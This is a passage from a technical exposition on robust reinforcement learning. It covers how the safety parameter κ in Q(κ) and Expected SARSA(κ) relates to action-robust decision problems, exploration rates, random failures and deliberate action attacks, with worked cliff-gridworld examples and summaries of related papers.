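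The other gap is in the convergence proof for Expected SARSA(κ). *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, explains that ordinary SARSA reaches the optimal Q-values if the exploration rate ε shrinks to zero but exploration never stops altogether. Setting ε to 1/n on the nth visit to a state meets this condition. A rate of 1/n² shrinks too fast, and the agent would make only a finite number of random moves there. For Expected SARSA(κ) with a fixed κ, Klima and colleagues could prove convergence only for a constant ε. They conjectured that it also holds for a shrinking ε, but Klima still listed the question as open in the thesis in October 2019.

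If κ stays fixed and ε shrinks to 0 properly, Expected SARSA(κ) converges to the same table as Q(κ). This follows from a lemma that Klima and colleagues used in the 2019 paper for the case where κ falls to 0. The lemma allows the learning target to contain an extra error, as long as that error goes to 0. We can apply it to the distance from the robust table with κ fixed. The targets of Expected SARSA(κ) and Q(κ) then differ only because of the agent's random moves. The difference is γ(1 − κ)ε times the gap between the best Q-value in the next state and the plain average of that state's Q-values. With γ below 1 and bounded rewards, the Q-values stay bounded, so this error goes to 0 as ε does. The lemma's other conditions hold as before.

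### The action-robust decision problem

Klima and colleagues started from a learning rule and proved that it converges, whereas Tessler and colleagues started from the problem that such a rule should solve. In their action-robust decision problem, the environment carries out the agent's action with probability 1 − κ and an adversary's action with probability κ. The value of an agent's policy is its expected discounted return against the adversary that lowers that return the most, and the best policy has the highest value. This makes the problem a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

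In many zero-sum games a player has to act at random to avoid being predictable. Anyone who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors will lose to an opponent who notices. Tessler and colleagues prove that the agent in their problem has no need for this, and that some fixed choice of action in each state is always optimal. The reason is visible in the equation for the value of a state:

V(s) = (1 − κ) max [ r(s, a) + γ V(s′) ] + κ min [ r(s, b) + γ V(s′) ]

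The agent chooses a and the adversary chooses b, and V(s′) is the average value of the states that the chosen action may lead to. The agent's choice affects only the first term and the adversary's only the second, because the two never act at the same time. At the cliff edge, the adversary's best move is "down" whether the agent planned to go right or up, so the agent gains nothing by hiding its plan. For the same reason, an attacker who knows the grid but not the agent's policy can do as much damage to the best policy as one who knows both.

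The expressions in brackets are Q-values, so this is the equation that the robust table satisfies. Q(κ) therefore learns the solution to the action-robust decision problem from experience. Tessler and colleagues calculate the same solution by policy iteration. They find the agent's best policy against a fixed adversary, improve the adversary against that policy, and repeat. Each round multiplies the remaining error by at most γ. As Liu and colleagues point out, this method requires the designer to know the rewards and transition probabilities in advance.

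Tessler and colleagues also define a version for continuous actions, such as motor forces, in which the adversary interferes at every step but only slightly. The environment carries out (1 − κ)a + κb, a blend of the agent's action a and the adversary's action b. In this version the agent may need to be unpredictable. Suppose there is one state, actions range from −1 to 1, and the reward is the square of the blended action. With κ = 0.1, if the agent always plays 1, the adversary always plays −1, so the blend is 0.8 and the reward is 0.64. If the agent instead chooses 1 or −1 at random with equal probability, the adversary can't reliably push the blend towards zero, and the average reward is at least 0.81.

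*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a similar model, in which the adversary adds a disturbance of limited size to each action. In both models the parameter limits how strongly the adversary can disturb an action, not how often, so a designer could not set it by counting attacks.

### The set of worlds that κ defines

Designers who do not know exactly how an environment behaves can use a robust decision problem, which replaces the single model of the environment with a set of models. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a game in which an adversary picks the transition probabilities from the set, and a policy must meet the safety requirement against every possible adversary. The designer normally has to specify the set, but Tessler and colleagues show that their problem is a special case of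 the robust problem in which κ determines the set.

Suppose κ = 0.1 and the agent, at the cliff edge, chooses "right". The set contains every world in which the agent moves right at least 90% of the time, with the other 10% split in any way among the results of its four possible moves. In the worst of these worlds, the agent falls off the cliff 10% of the time. At κ = 0 the set contains only the original grid, and each higher setting includes all the worlds from the lower ones.

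Liu and colleagues connect this set to total variation distance, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. By this measure, every behavior in the set is within κ of the agent's intended policy. If the agent always picks the same action in a given state, the set contains every behavior within that distance, but if it chooses between two actions with equal probability, the set contains only some of them. At κ = 0.1, the adversary can then shift the probabilities to 45% and 55%, while a total variation distance of 0.1 would allow 40% and 60%.

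According to *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), finding the best policy for an arbitrary set of models is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on all large problems. The set that κ defines avoids this difficulty because the adversary can choose the worst case in each state separately. Tessler and colleagues see a major advantage in having the designer supply one number instead of describing the possible models, but they acknowledge that the set does not cover every kind of disturbance. On the cliff grid, for example, no setting of κ covers a gust that blows the agent two cells sideways, because none of the agent's own moves would take it there.

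Preparing only for the worst case may also make a policy too cautious. *Best-Effort Policies* gives the example of a drone flying in wind, where this may happen because the wind does not depend on how the drone flies. Several policies may be equally good in the worst case but differ in ordinary weather, and the paper proposes an algorithm for choosing between them.

### When the matched setting is best

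The action-robust decision problem gives an argument for setting κ equal to the attack rate p. Suppose that, after deployment, an attacker takes over each step with probability p, independently of the other steps, and always chooses the action that does the most long-run harm. Any policy's expected return is then exactly its value in the action-robust decision problem with κ = p. An agent that has finished learning at κ = p has the policy with the highest such value, so an agent trained at any other setting cannot do better.

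A κ that differs from the true attack rate p may still do as well as one that matches it. In the earlier example with states A and B, the agent's preference flipped at κ = 0.021. If p is 0.01 and the Q-values are as given there, A is the better choice, and the agent chooses A at every κ from 0 up to the flip point.

The argument depends on these assumptions:

- The chance of an attack is the same at every step and does not depend on earlier steps. An attacker who strikes exactly once in each 13-move episode has an average rate of only 0.077 but can wait until the agent is next to the cliff.
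- The attacker always does the most harmful thing available. With a clumsier attacker, or with random failures, a lower κ may do better.
- The attacker can use only the actions on the agent's own list.
- The designer wants the highest expected return, with the same rewards and discounting as in training. Someone who needs to keep the chance of a fall below 1% has a different problem.
- The agent has finished learning and its table is exact. The argument does not cover the early stages of training, or a neural network that only approximates the Q-values.
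- The agent makes no random moves of its own once it is in use.

A designer who knows only an upper limit on the attack rate can still get a guarantee. Suppose the limit is 0.1 and the agent uses κ = 0.1, so it chooses state B, with a value of −6.20. B is worth −6.04 if a worst-case attacker strikes at a rate of 0.02, and −6.10 if someone takes over 10% of the time but picks actions at random. As long as the limit holds, the agent never does worse than −6.20 on average. But B is not always the best choice, because A would have been worth −5.92 at a true rate of 0.02. The set reading guarantees a minimum expected return, while the forecast reading gives the best expected return if the forecast is correct.

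### How much experience the agent needs

Klima and colleagues prove that the agent eventually reaches the robust table, but not how long this takes. Liu and colleagues provide bounds for undiscounted tasks with S states, A actions, episodes of exactly H steps and rewards between 0 and 1. Because the number of steps is fixed, they can calculate the values backwards from the last step, and they prove that a deterministic policy is again optimal.

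The paper's main algorithm, ARRLC, builds a model of the environment from experience and keeps an upper and a lower estimate of each Q-value. The agent picks the action with the highest upper estimate, and a simulated attacker picks the action with the lowest lower estimate. During training, the algorithm carries out the attacker's choice with probability κ, which makes ARRLC better suited to a simulator than to a real robot. But after each episode, it gives the designer a range that, with high probability, contains the current policy's expected return under worst-case attack.

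ARRLC needs on the order of SAH³/d² episodes to get within d of the best possible return when d is small, ignoring logarithmic factors. Its regret, the total shortfall over K episodes compared with the best policy, grows as √(SAH³K) when K is large, so the average shortfall per episode halves each time the number of episodes quadruples.

These rates match the known lower limits for ordinary reinforcement learning without attacks, so guarding against attacks does not slow learning in this sense. Liu and colleagues derive the lower limit from the case κ = 0, which shows that no algorithm can have a better bound across all settings but leaves open whether learning could be faster at a particular setting such as 0.1.

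General algorithms for two-player zero-sum games can also solve the problem, but their bounds are worse by a factor of A or H². In a general game, the result of a step depends on both players' actions, so if each player has four actions, there are 16 combinations to learn about in every state. Here only one player acts at a time, so there are only four actions to learn about in each state.

Liu and colleagues also present a version that, like Q(κ), does not build a model of the environment. Its bound is SAH⁵/d² episodes, which is 10,000 times the bound for the model-based version when H = 100. Doubling the episode length multiplies the bound by 8 with a model and by 32 without one.

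The bounds are useful for comparisons like these, but not for planning a training run. In the cliff grid, after the rewards are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, d = 1 corresponds to 99 points on the original scale, or roughly one fall. Even with a model and d = 1, the grid's 48 cells and 4 actions would require about 192 million episodes at H = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. Klima and colleagues trained their agents for 100,000 episodes.

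### A rate per step

Under the forecast and set readings, κ is a probability per step, so the chance of at least one attack in an episode of n steps is 1 − (1 − κ)ⁿ.

| κ | 13 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.3% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01 | 12% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 75% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

On the shortest route across the cliff grid, κ = 0.1 describes an attacker who interferes in three episodes out of four. Not every attack causes a fall, but eleven cells on that route are exposed, so a worst-case attacker at this rate would knock the agent off the cliff on 69% of attempts. The top route takes 17 moves, which raises the chance of at least one attack from 75% to 83%. The agent still gains from the detour because few of those attacks can do serious harm.

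A designer who starts from a risk per episode has to convert it to a per-step κ. If there is a 10% chance of at least one attack in an episode of n steps, the matching κ is 1 − 0.9^(1/n), which is 0.0081 for 13 steps and about 0.0001 for 1,000 steps. κ also needs adjusting for episode length when it is read as a preference. The agent applies the same weight at every step, so a κ that makes it mildly cautious in a short task can make it extremely cautious in a long one.

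The meaning of κ also depends on the length of a step. For a robot that makes ten decisions per second, κ = 0.01 means about one attack every ten seconds. If an engineer upgrades the controller to 100 decisions per second without changing κ, the rate rises to about one attack every second. Lowering κ to 0.001 restores the original rate, but each attack now lasts a tenth as long, so the agent prepares for a milder attacker than before the upgrade.

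## How the parameter combines with the exploration rate

Like κ, the exploration rate ε is the probability at each step that something other than the agent's best judgement decides the next move. In SARSA and Expected SARSA, ε affects the learning target, so it makes the agent cautious even without a safety parameter. The targets in Q-learning and Q(κ) do not depend on ε.

### Exploration as hidden caution

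With ε-greedy choice, Expected SARSA values the next state as follows:

V(s′) = (1 − ε) max Q(s′, a′) + ε × (the plain average of Q(s′, a′) over all actions)

This formula has the same form as the rule for Q(κ), with a random mover in place of the attacker. For the edge cell in column 5, whose Q-values are −7, −9, −9 and −113, it gives −9.75 at ε = 0.1. Q(κ) gives the same value at κ = 0.026, about a quarter of the exploration rate, because a random move goes over the cliff one time in four. If three of the four moves ended in the same fall, the equivalent κ would be 0.075. The caution from exploration depends on how many actions are harmful, unlike the caution from κ, which depends only on the worst action.

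We can estimate how much exploration it takes to make an Expected SARSA agent switch from the edge route to the middle route. A fall loses between 102 and 111 points, depending on the column, and these losses add up to 1,065 points over the ten edge cells directly above the cliff. The agent steps down at random with probability ε/4 in each of these cells, so the edge route loses about 266ε points to falls. The middle route avoids nearly all of this loss but takes two extra moves, which lose one point each. The two routes are about equal when 266ε = 2, or ε ≈ 0.0075. For Q(κ), the same estimate gives 1,065κ = 2, or κ ≈ 0.002.

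John (1994), in the one-page conference paper *When the Best Move Isn't Optimal*, applied to Q-learning the idea that an agent should plan for its own exploration, and later authors credit John with the update above. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, illustrate the idea with a task with three states and two actions. In one state, the first action is worth 75.8 and the second 74.9 to an agent that never explores, so it should pick the first. But the first action leads to a state where a wrong move loses a lot of reward. If the agent explores half the time, the values become 58.6 and 58.8, and the second action is better.

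Singh and colleagues also prove that SARSA with a fixed ε converges to the best policy among those that explore at that rate, which Q-learning generally does not find. The proof requires the learning rate to shrink to zero. They acknowledge that this is somewhat self-contradictory, because the agent keeps exploring forever but eventually learns nothing from it.

Designers often reduce ε as training goes on, and the hidden caution then fades. On the cliff grid, the agent eventually goes back to walking along the edge, which can make falls more common even though it makes fewer random moves. At ε = 0.01, an Expected SARSA agent whose values have settled takes the middle route and falls on about 0.26% of its attempts to cross. At ε = 0.005, it goes back to the edge, where eleven exposed cells each carry a 0.125% risk, and it falls on about 1.4% of attempts, roughly five times as often.

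A Q(κ) agent with κ = 0.01 stays on the middle route at both exploration rates, so halving ε halves the number of falls. The designer can then use κ to control how cautious the agent is and choose ε based on what helps it learn.

### Averaging over moves instead of sampling them

SARSA and Expected SARSA have the same hidden caution on average, but SARSA's varies much more from visit to visit. When a SARSA agent enters the edge cell in column 5 with ε = 0.1, the value it uses is −7 on most visits and −113 on one visit in 40. These values have an average of −9.75 and a standard deviation of 16.5, while Expected SARSA uses −9.75 every time.

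Expected SARSA first appeared as a textbook exercise in 1998, according to *Insights in Reinforcement Learning* (van Hasselt, 2011). *A Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Expected Sarsa* (van Seijen, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2009) studies it more fully and proves that it converges under the same conditions as SARSA and that its updates have lower variance, which allows higher learning rates. If the environment is deterministic, the updates have no variance, and the learning rate can be 1. Van Hasselt shows that the advantage over SARSA is greatest when the agent explores a lot and the Q-values in a state are far apart, conditions that both hold at the edge of a cliff.

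Klima and colleagues saw the effect of this variance in their grid tests. With ε fixed at 0.1, SARSA learned different paths at different learning rates, while the other methods' results did not change. A designer who relies on SARSA's implicit caution may therefore get more or less of it depending on the learning rate, which has nothing to do with safety.

Q(κ) deals with attacks in the way that Expected SARSA deals with exploration, by calculating the average instead of waiting for examples.

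### The combined weights

Expected SARSA(κ) takes both averages at once. With ε-greedy choice among n actions, its value for the next state is:

V(s′) = (1 − κ) [ (1 − ε) max Q(s′, a′) + (ε/n) Σ Q(s′, a′) ] + κ min Q(s′, a′)

With four actions and both parameters at 0.1, the weights are:

- **Best action:** 0.9 × (0.9 + 0.025) = 0.8325
- **Worst action:** 0.9 × 0.025 + 0.1 = 0.1225
- **Each of the other two:** 0.9 × 0.025 = 0.0225

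The weight on the worst action is slightly below 0.1 + 0.025, because the agent cannot explore on a step that an attacker has taken. The table compares the four rules for the edge cell in column 5.

| Rule | Weight on best | Weight on each middle action | Weight on worst | Value of the cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1 | 0 | 0 | −7.00 |
| Expected SARSA | 0.925 | 0.025 | 0.025 | −9.75 |
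| Q(κ) | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | −17.60 |
| Expected SARSA(κ) | 0.8325 | 0.0225 | 0.1225 | −20.08 |

At these settings, most of the caution comes from κ. If ε drops to 0.01, the Expected SARSA value rises to −7.28, nearly the Q-learning value, while the Expected SARSA(κ) value rises only to −17.85. At ε = 0, the Expected SARSA(κ) value reaches −17.60 and its rule is the same as Q(κ).

At κ = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, exploration rather than κ is the main reason for caution, and the choice of update rule matters a great deal. This κ is below the threshold of 0.002, so a Q(κ) agent walks along the edge. It accounts for rare attacks but not for its own random moves, which are 25 times as likely to send it over the cliff, and it falls on about a quarter of its attempts. An Expected SARSA(κ) agent accounts for both and stays away from the edge.

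### When the combination hedges twice

The combined weights are correct for an agent that explores at rate ε and also faces attacks at rate κ. This happens during training if real attacks occur, or in use if the agent never stops exploring. In other situations, the adjustments for exploration and attacks can overlap or guard against something that will not happen.

The most common case is an agent that stops exploring once training ends. Its values still include a penalty for random moves that it will no longer make. Suppose again that κ = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, and that the true attack rate is also 0.001. Expected SARSA(κ) learns the middle route. Once exploration is off, attacks on the edge route would reduce the return by about one point per episode on average, while the detour reduces it by two. The agent therefore scores about one point per episode less than a Q(κ) agent with the same κ.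 The loss is small, but the agent is too cautious even though the designer set κ correctly.

A designer can also count exploration accidents twice when estimating κ. Suppose the agent takes the worst action on 3.5% of the steps in a training log. If 2.5% come from exploration and 1% from attacks, κ should be 0.01, and the worst action gets a weight of about 0.035. A designer who instead sets κ = 0.035 in Expected SARSA(κ) gives the worst action a weight of 0.059, about 70% too much.

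In the remaining case, the agent stores a random step down under "right", the action it had chosen. A target that also averages over exploratory moves then counts the resulting fall twice, just as κ counts a misrecorded attack twice. Storing the fall under "down" again avoids this.

### What the parameter cannot prevent during learning

Harm during learning depends on where the agent goes and how often it moves at random there. The parameter κ changes only where the agent goes. Next to the cliff, with four actions and ε = 0.1, the agent has a 2.5% chance per step of stepping off at random, whether κ is 0 or 0.5.

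Changing the route can still prevent most of the falls. At ε = 0.1, a Q-learning agent on the edge route falls on about 24% of its attempts, while an agent on the middle route falls on about 3%. Most of that 3% comes from the start cell, which is on every route and has the cliff immediately to its right. The agent has about a 2.6% chance of falling before it leaves that cell. No value of κ reduces this chance, but lowering ε to 0.01 cuts it to about 0.25%.

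These figures apply to an agent that has already learned which cells are dangerous. Early in training, κ has little effect until the agent has fallen a few times, although Klima and colleagues found that the κ methods earned more reward than the others over the first 100 episodes, especially under attack.

Lowering ε to prevent accidents also delays the protection that κ provides against attacks, because the agent learns the value of stepping off by exploring. At ε = 0.01, it needs about 1,200 visits to an edge cell for a 95% chance of having stepped off at least once, ten times as many as at ε = 0.1. A designer can avoid this delay by giving the agent the missing values from a simulator or from prior knowledge.

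Some methods do link κ to the rate of harmful moves during training. ARRLC, for example, carries out its simulated attacks, so a higher κ leads to more harmful moves. These moves also serve as exploration.

### Planning for the agent's own exploration

The most developed account of hidden caution comes from Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2018), in *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited*. They look for the best policy when a fixed exploration policy picks the action with probability ε, and show that this is equivalent to an ordinary decision problem with altered rewards and transitions. In the altered problem, choosing "right" means moving right with probability 1 − ε and otherwise moving at random. The action-robust decision problem, which Efroni and Mannor studied with Tessler, is the same except that an adversary replaces the random mover.

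Shani and colleagues prove that once an agent has learned the best policy for a given exploration rate ε, using that policy with less exploration never lowers its expected return below what it was at ε. This justifies the common practice of exploring less after training than during it. But the return does not necessarily keep rising as exploration falls. In their counterexample, the policy learned at a rate of 0.25 is worth 0.7875 at that rate, 0.81 at a rate of 0.1 and 0.80 with no exploration, before discounting. They also show that the guarantee fails for a robot that explores by adding random noise to continuous actions.

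For each state s, L(s) is the average loss from making one exploratory move there and acting optimally afterwards. With exact values, an exploring agent loses at most εL / (1 − γ) compared with the optimal policy, where L is the largest L(s). For the edge cell in column 5, the four moves lose 0, 2, 2 and 106 points without discounting, so L(s) is 27.5, compared with 1 for the cell above. The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, it allows a loss of about 280 points on the cliff grid, while an agent on the middle route loses fewer than ten.

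The bound is more useful as a guide to where the agent should explore. If ε varies from state to state, the bound depends on the largest product of ε(s) and L(s), so the designer can lower it by making the agent explore less where a random move does the most damage. On the cliff grid, a rate of 0.1 in the upper rows and 0.004 along the edge would make the two products about equal. This would reduce the random falls that κ cannot prevent. But the agent would step off an edge cell only once per thousand visits, so it would learn about the cliff as slowly as if it waited for attacks at a rate of 0.001.

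Shani and colleagues tested an exploration rate that varies by state on a modified cliff grid, which is divided in half by a barrier with a narrow passage. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, falling gives −1 and ends the episode, and the first three cells above the cliff give a tiny reward. The agent had to explore a lot to find the passage, so they set ε to 0.3. In 2,000 runs per algorithm, the methods that planned for exploration improved faster than Q-learning because they learned sooner which areas to avoid.

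However, at ε = 0.3 the hidden caution is so strong that the best policy for an exploring agent is to stay in the left half and never try to reach the goal. When the researchers lowered ε to 0.1 in and around the passage, the methods that accounted for exploration did better, but Q-learning did not improve.

### Two ways to record a random move

The paper compares two versions of its method. The "expected" version records each outcome under the action the agent carried out and averages over exploration in the target, as Expected SARSA does. The "surrogate" version records each outcome under the action the agent chose and treats exploration as noise in the environment. In theory both versions lead to the same policy, because their Q-values rank actions in the same order in every state.

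In practice the results differed. Shani and colleagues tried both versions on five Atari games in which one wrong action can end the episode. They changed only the update in double DQN, a standard algorithm for neural networks, and used ε = 0.01. The table shows the average scores during training, with 90% confidence intervals.

| Game | Double DQN | Expected version | Surrogate version |
|---|---|---|---|
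| Breakout | 350 ± 4 | 356 ± 6 | 357 ± 4 |
| Fishing Derby | −45 ± 9 | −35 ± 27 | −8 ± 8 |
| Frostbite | 1,191 ± 171 | 794 ± 158 | 1,908 ± 162 |
| Q*bert | 13,221 ± 565 | 13,431 ± 178 | 14,240 ± 225 |
| River Raid | 8,602 ± 205 | 8,811 ± 645 | 11,476 ± 79 |

The surrogate version did clearly better than double DQN in most of the games. The expected version was not clearly better in any game, and it was worse in Frostbite. Since both versions plan for exploration, planning alone cannot explain the gains, which probably come partly from how the network learns from data labelled with the chosen action. The scores measure reward rather than accidents, so they are only indirect evidence about safety.

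On simulated robots, where the agent explored by adding noise to each action, the benefit sometimes disappeared when the noise was removed. On the Hopper task, the surrogate version scored 2,566 during training, with noise, against 1,864 for the standard algorithm. Without noise, the surrogate version scored 3,037 and the standard algorithm 3,099. On HalfCheetah, the surrogate version was well ahead with and without noise.

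The expected version is the safer choice for a designer who wants to add κ. The minimum in the κ rule should be the value of carrying out the attacker's action, but in the surrogate version, the entry for "down" is the value of choosing "down" and sometimes moving elsewhere by chance. For the edge cell in column 5 at ε = 0.1, this entry is about −105 instead of −113, so the rule would understate the harm from an attack.

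### Ruling out harmful exploration in advance

Another approach changes which actions the agent explores. *Smart Exploration in Reinforcement Learning using Bounded Uncertainty Models* (van Hulst, Heemels and Antunes, 2025) assumes that the designer can supply a set of possible models that includes the true one. The method uses this set to calculate upper and lower bounds on each optimal Q-value. If the upper bound for one action is below the lower bound for another, the first action cannot be the best, so the agent can stop trying it.

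Suppose the designer knows roughly where the cliff is, and the bounds for an edge cell are −20 to −7 for "right" and −113 to −90 for "down". The best case for "down" (−90) is worse than the worst case for "right" (−20), so the agent can rule out "down" before its first visit. This would remove the 2.5% chance of a random step off the edge, which κ leaves unchanged. Van Hulst and colleagues prove that Q-learning still finds the optimal policy if the agent keeps visiting every state, even though it never tries some actions.

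However, their aim is faster learning, not safety. The method can favor actions with wide bounds because it can learn more from them, and an action that might be either excellent or disastrous has very wide bounds. The guarantee also holds only if the designer's set of models includes the true one.

Combining this approach with Q(κ) would take one more step, because if the agent never tries "down", that action's table entry stays at its initial value of zero and the minimum in the κ rule doesn't reflect the cliff. The designer could set the entry to the lower bound of −113 and leave "down" out of the maximum. The agent could then hedge against being pushed off the cliff without ever having fallen.

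## How the parameter combines with random failures and noise

A step can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to exploration. When the environment is noisy, the motors carry out the agent's chosen action, but the result varies. For example, a robot on ice may turn its wheels to go right and slide down instead. In a random failure, a fault replaces the chosen action with a random one. In a deliberate attack, someone replaces it with the most harmful one.

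In the first workshop paper on κ, Klima and colleagues list a hacker, an earthquake and a mechanical defect as reasons a controller might not follow its intended policy. The cause alone doesn't determine how the learning rule should treat the problem. An earthquake that shakes the floor under a robot adds noise, while one that damages its wiring may cause random failures. A mechanical defect that always turns the robot towards the cliff does as much harm there as an attacker would.

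An agent doesn't need a safety parameter to handle noise if it trains in the conditions in which it will work. Suppose wind blows the robot off the edge cell in row 2, column 5 on 2% of its moves, whichever way it tries to go. If the later values stay the same, moving right is worth 0.98 × (−7) + 0.02 × (−113) = −9.12, and ordinary Q-learning finds this value by averaging the results it observes. Raising κ because of the wind would therefore make the agent guard against it twice. In a footnote to their 2019 paper, Klima and colleagues also distinguish the transition probabilities, which belong to the environment, from κ, which belongs to the agent's internal model.

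### The average instead of the minimum

To hedge against random failures, the designer can replace the minimum in Q(κ) with the plain average of the Q-values in the next state:

V(s′) = (1 − κ) max Q(s′, a′) + (κ/n) Σ Q(s′, a′)

Here n is the number of actions and κ is the probability of failure at each step. This is the Expected SARSA formula with κ in place of ε. Klima and colleagues note that an earlier convergence proof for agents that never stop exploring therefore also covers random failures at a fixed κ.

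The four Q-values of the edge cell in column 5 are −7, −9, −9 and −113, with an average of −34.5. In the cell directly above it, moving right or down is worth −8 and moving up or left is worth −10. With κ = 0.1 and the trained Q-learning table, the two cells have these values:

| Assumed other controller | Edge cell | Cell above |
|---|---|---|
| None | −7.00 | −8.00 |
| Picks at random | −9.75 | −8.10 |
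| Picks the worst action | −17.60 | −8.20 |

At the edge, the minimum subtracts 10.6 points for the danger and the average subtracts 2.75, so an agent that uses the minimum when failures are only random subtracts almost four times as much as it should. A robot with twelve actions, one of them disastrous and the rest about equally good, would subtract about twelve times as much as it should.

The excess can change the route. By the earlier estimates, the edge route becomes worse than the middle route when the rate of random moves exceeds about 0.0075, or when the rate of worst-case attacks exceeds about 0.002. Suppose random failures occur at a rate of 0.004. Falls from the edge then lose about one point per episode on average, so the two-move detour isn't worth taking. An agent that uses the minimum with κ = 0.004 takes the detour anyway and scores about one point less per episode than it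 would on the edge route.

At a failure rate of 0.1, both rules move the agent away from the edge. On the middle route, in row 1, the robot falls only if random failures push it down twice in a row. Excluding falls from the start cell, which is on every route, such falls lose well under one point per episode, so the agent stays in row 1 under the average. Under the minimum, two pushes in a row have a probability of 0.01 at each of ten columns. The expected loss is then more than ten points, so the agent moves up to row 0. If the disturbances are really random, it loses about another point per episode by doing this.

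If the software offers only the minimum, no single smaller κ can imitate random failures in every cell. As calculated earlier, 0.026 gives the edge cell the right value, but the cell above it would need 0.05.

Modelling failures with a random controller assumes that a faulty robot moves at random. But knowing how a motor fails can matter more than knowing how often it fails. At κ = 0.1, a fault that always sends the robot left wastes two moves at the edge, so the cell is worth −7.2. A fault that always sends it down makes the cell worth −17.6, the same as under an attacker.

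The same rule can include both random failures and attacks. If random failures occur on 10% of steps and attacks on 1%, the edge cell is worth 0.89 × (−7) + 0.1 × (−34.5) + 0.01 × (−113) = −10.81. A designer who adds the two rates together and uses the minimum with κ = 0.11 gets −18.66, mostly because this treats random failures, which are usually harmless, as worst cases.

To set the two rates separately, the designer needs to tell failures from attacks in a log. At an edge cell where the agent chose "right", about a third of the random failures that change the action should send it down, while a worst-case attacker would send it down every time. With four actions, one in four random failures picks the action the agent had already chosen and can't be seen in the log, so a failure rate of 10% appears as a deviation on 7.5% of steps. The formula uses the rate of all failures, so the designer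 should divide the observed rate by 0.75.

### Faults that come at bad moments

A failure's effect may be random even when its timing is not. For example, a motor might fail mainly under heavy load, which could be when the robot is in a difficult situation. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2025) treats timing and effect separately. Its training method, MARTA, is for teams of agents that work together, and it adds two learners. The Switcher chooses when a fault occurs and which agent it affects. The Adversary chooses the faulty agent's actions, either at random or to do the most damage.

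The Switcher loses a fixed amount c for each fault it triggers, so it triggers one only where the expected damage is greater than c. On the cliff grid, a random move loses 27.5 points on average in the edge cell in column 5 and one point in the cell above. With c = 10, the Switcher would trigger faults along the edge but not in the upper rows. As c approaches zero, it gains from triggering them everywhere, and the agents become very cautious.

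Mguni and colleagues designed the cost to avoid that result because they think adversaries that directly oppose the agent often make it too pessimistic. In a simulated traffic junction, the Switcher concentrated its faults at the intersections and where cars enter and leave. Across the other tasks, the largest gains in final performance ranged from 21.4% in a game of tag to 116.7% in a combat game.

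Using a single κ means assuming that the failure rate is the same in row 0 as at the edge. The state-dependent version of the rule could use a higher rate for the edge cells.

### Which action the agent records

When a disturbance occurs during training, the agent can record the result under the intended action or under the executed one. As explained earlier, recording a fall under the intended action makes κ count attacks twice. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, found that some standard learning algorithms ignore changes to their actions, while others learn to avoid them.

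If the agent records executed actions, each table entry gives the value of actually executing that action, and attacks provide useful data about the worst action. With ε = 0.1 and attacks on 10% of steps, an agent that usually chooses "right" in an edge cell updates "down" on about 12% of its visits, compared with 2.5% without attacks. But the Q-learning target ignores the entry for "down", so the agent needs κ to take the attacks into account.

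If the agent records the actions it intended, the values in its table already reflect the attacks. With attacks on 10% of steps, the entry for "right" in the edge cell settles around 0.9 × (−7) + 0.1 × (−113) = −17.6, the value that Q(κ) would have given it at κ = 0.1. Setting κ = 0.1 as well counts the 10% chance of attack twice, so the agent learns as if it keeps control on only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of steps and loses it on the other 19%.

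The next table gives the edge cell's value under each combination, using the minimum in the κ rule and holding the values of later states fixed.

| Disturbance on 10% of training steps | Recorded action | κ = 0 | κ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Executed | −7.00 | −17.60 |
| Attacks | Intended | −17.60 | −27.14 |
| Random failures | Executed | −7.00 | −17.60 |
| Random failures | Intended | −9.75 | −19.29 |

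If the same disturbances continue after training, the correct value is −17.60 for attacks and −9.75 for random failures. For attacks, the designer can get this value by recording executed actions with κ = 0.1 or intended actions with κ = 0. For random failures, the minimum with κ = 0.1 is too cautious in both rows. The worst result combines both errors, and its 19% consists of 10% random moves and 9% worst-case moves. Recording executed actions and using the average instead of the minimum gives the correct −9.75.

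A designer who has to record intended actions can still use κ for attacks beyond those in training. If attacks occur at rate p₀ in training and the designer expects rate p in use, the right setting is:

κ = 1 − (1 − p) / (1 − p₀)

With a rate of 10% in training and 15% in use, this gives κ = 0.056. If the two rates are equal, κ is 0. If the rate is lower in use than in training, κ would have to be negative, which isn't permitted, so no setting can undo the extra caution.

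To record executed actions, the agent must know what they were. On the original cliff grid, it can infer them from where it ends up, because its four moves usually have four different results. In the top left corner, moving up and moving left both leave the agent where it is, but confusing them does no harm because the two entries should have the same value. Wind or ice makes the inference unreliable, since a robot that ends up one cell down may have slipped or may have obeyed a false command. A sensor on the motor would show which happened. The agent could also discard every step on which it lost control, if it can detect them. The table would then include no data from attacks, so they would be counted only once, through κ.

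Safety software creates a similar problem. The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes systems that check each action before the agent carries it out and replace unsafe ones with either a random safe action or the output of a backup controller. Suppose such a filter protects the edge cell and replaces "down" with a random safe move. If the agent records the result under "down", that entry settles at about −8.3, the average of the three safe moves. The lowest entry is then −9, and the cell is worth −7.2 at κ = 0.1. This value is correct if an attacker's commands must pass through the same filter. If the attacker can bypass it, the agent has almost no protection, because its table doesn't reflect the cliff.

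### The 2019 experiment with disturbances during training

Klima and colleagues tested their rules on two grids, with disturbances during training. On the cliff grid, they repeated an experiment by van Seijen and colleagues. The other was a puddle grid for two agents, with the same size and moves as the grid in the October 2018 paper. A robot that steps into a puddle earns a reward of −100 and goes back to the start.

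On each grid they compared Q(κ) and Expected SARSA(κ) with Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA in three training conditions:

- a deterministic one, in which every chosen action succeeds
- one in which a random action replaces the chosen one on 10% of steps
- one in which an attacker chooses the action on 10% of steps

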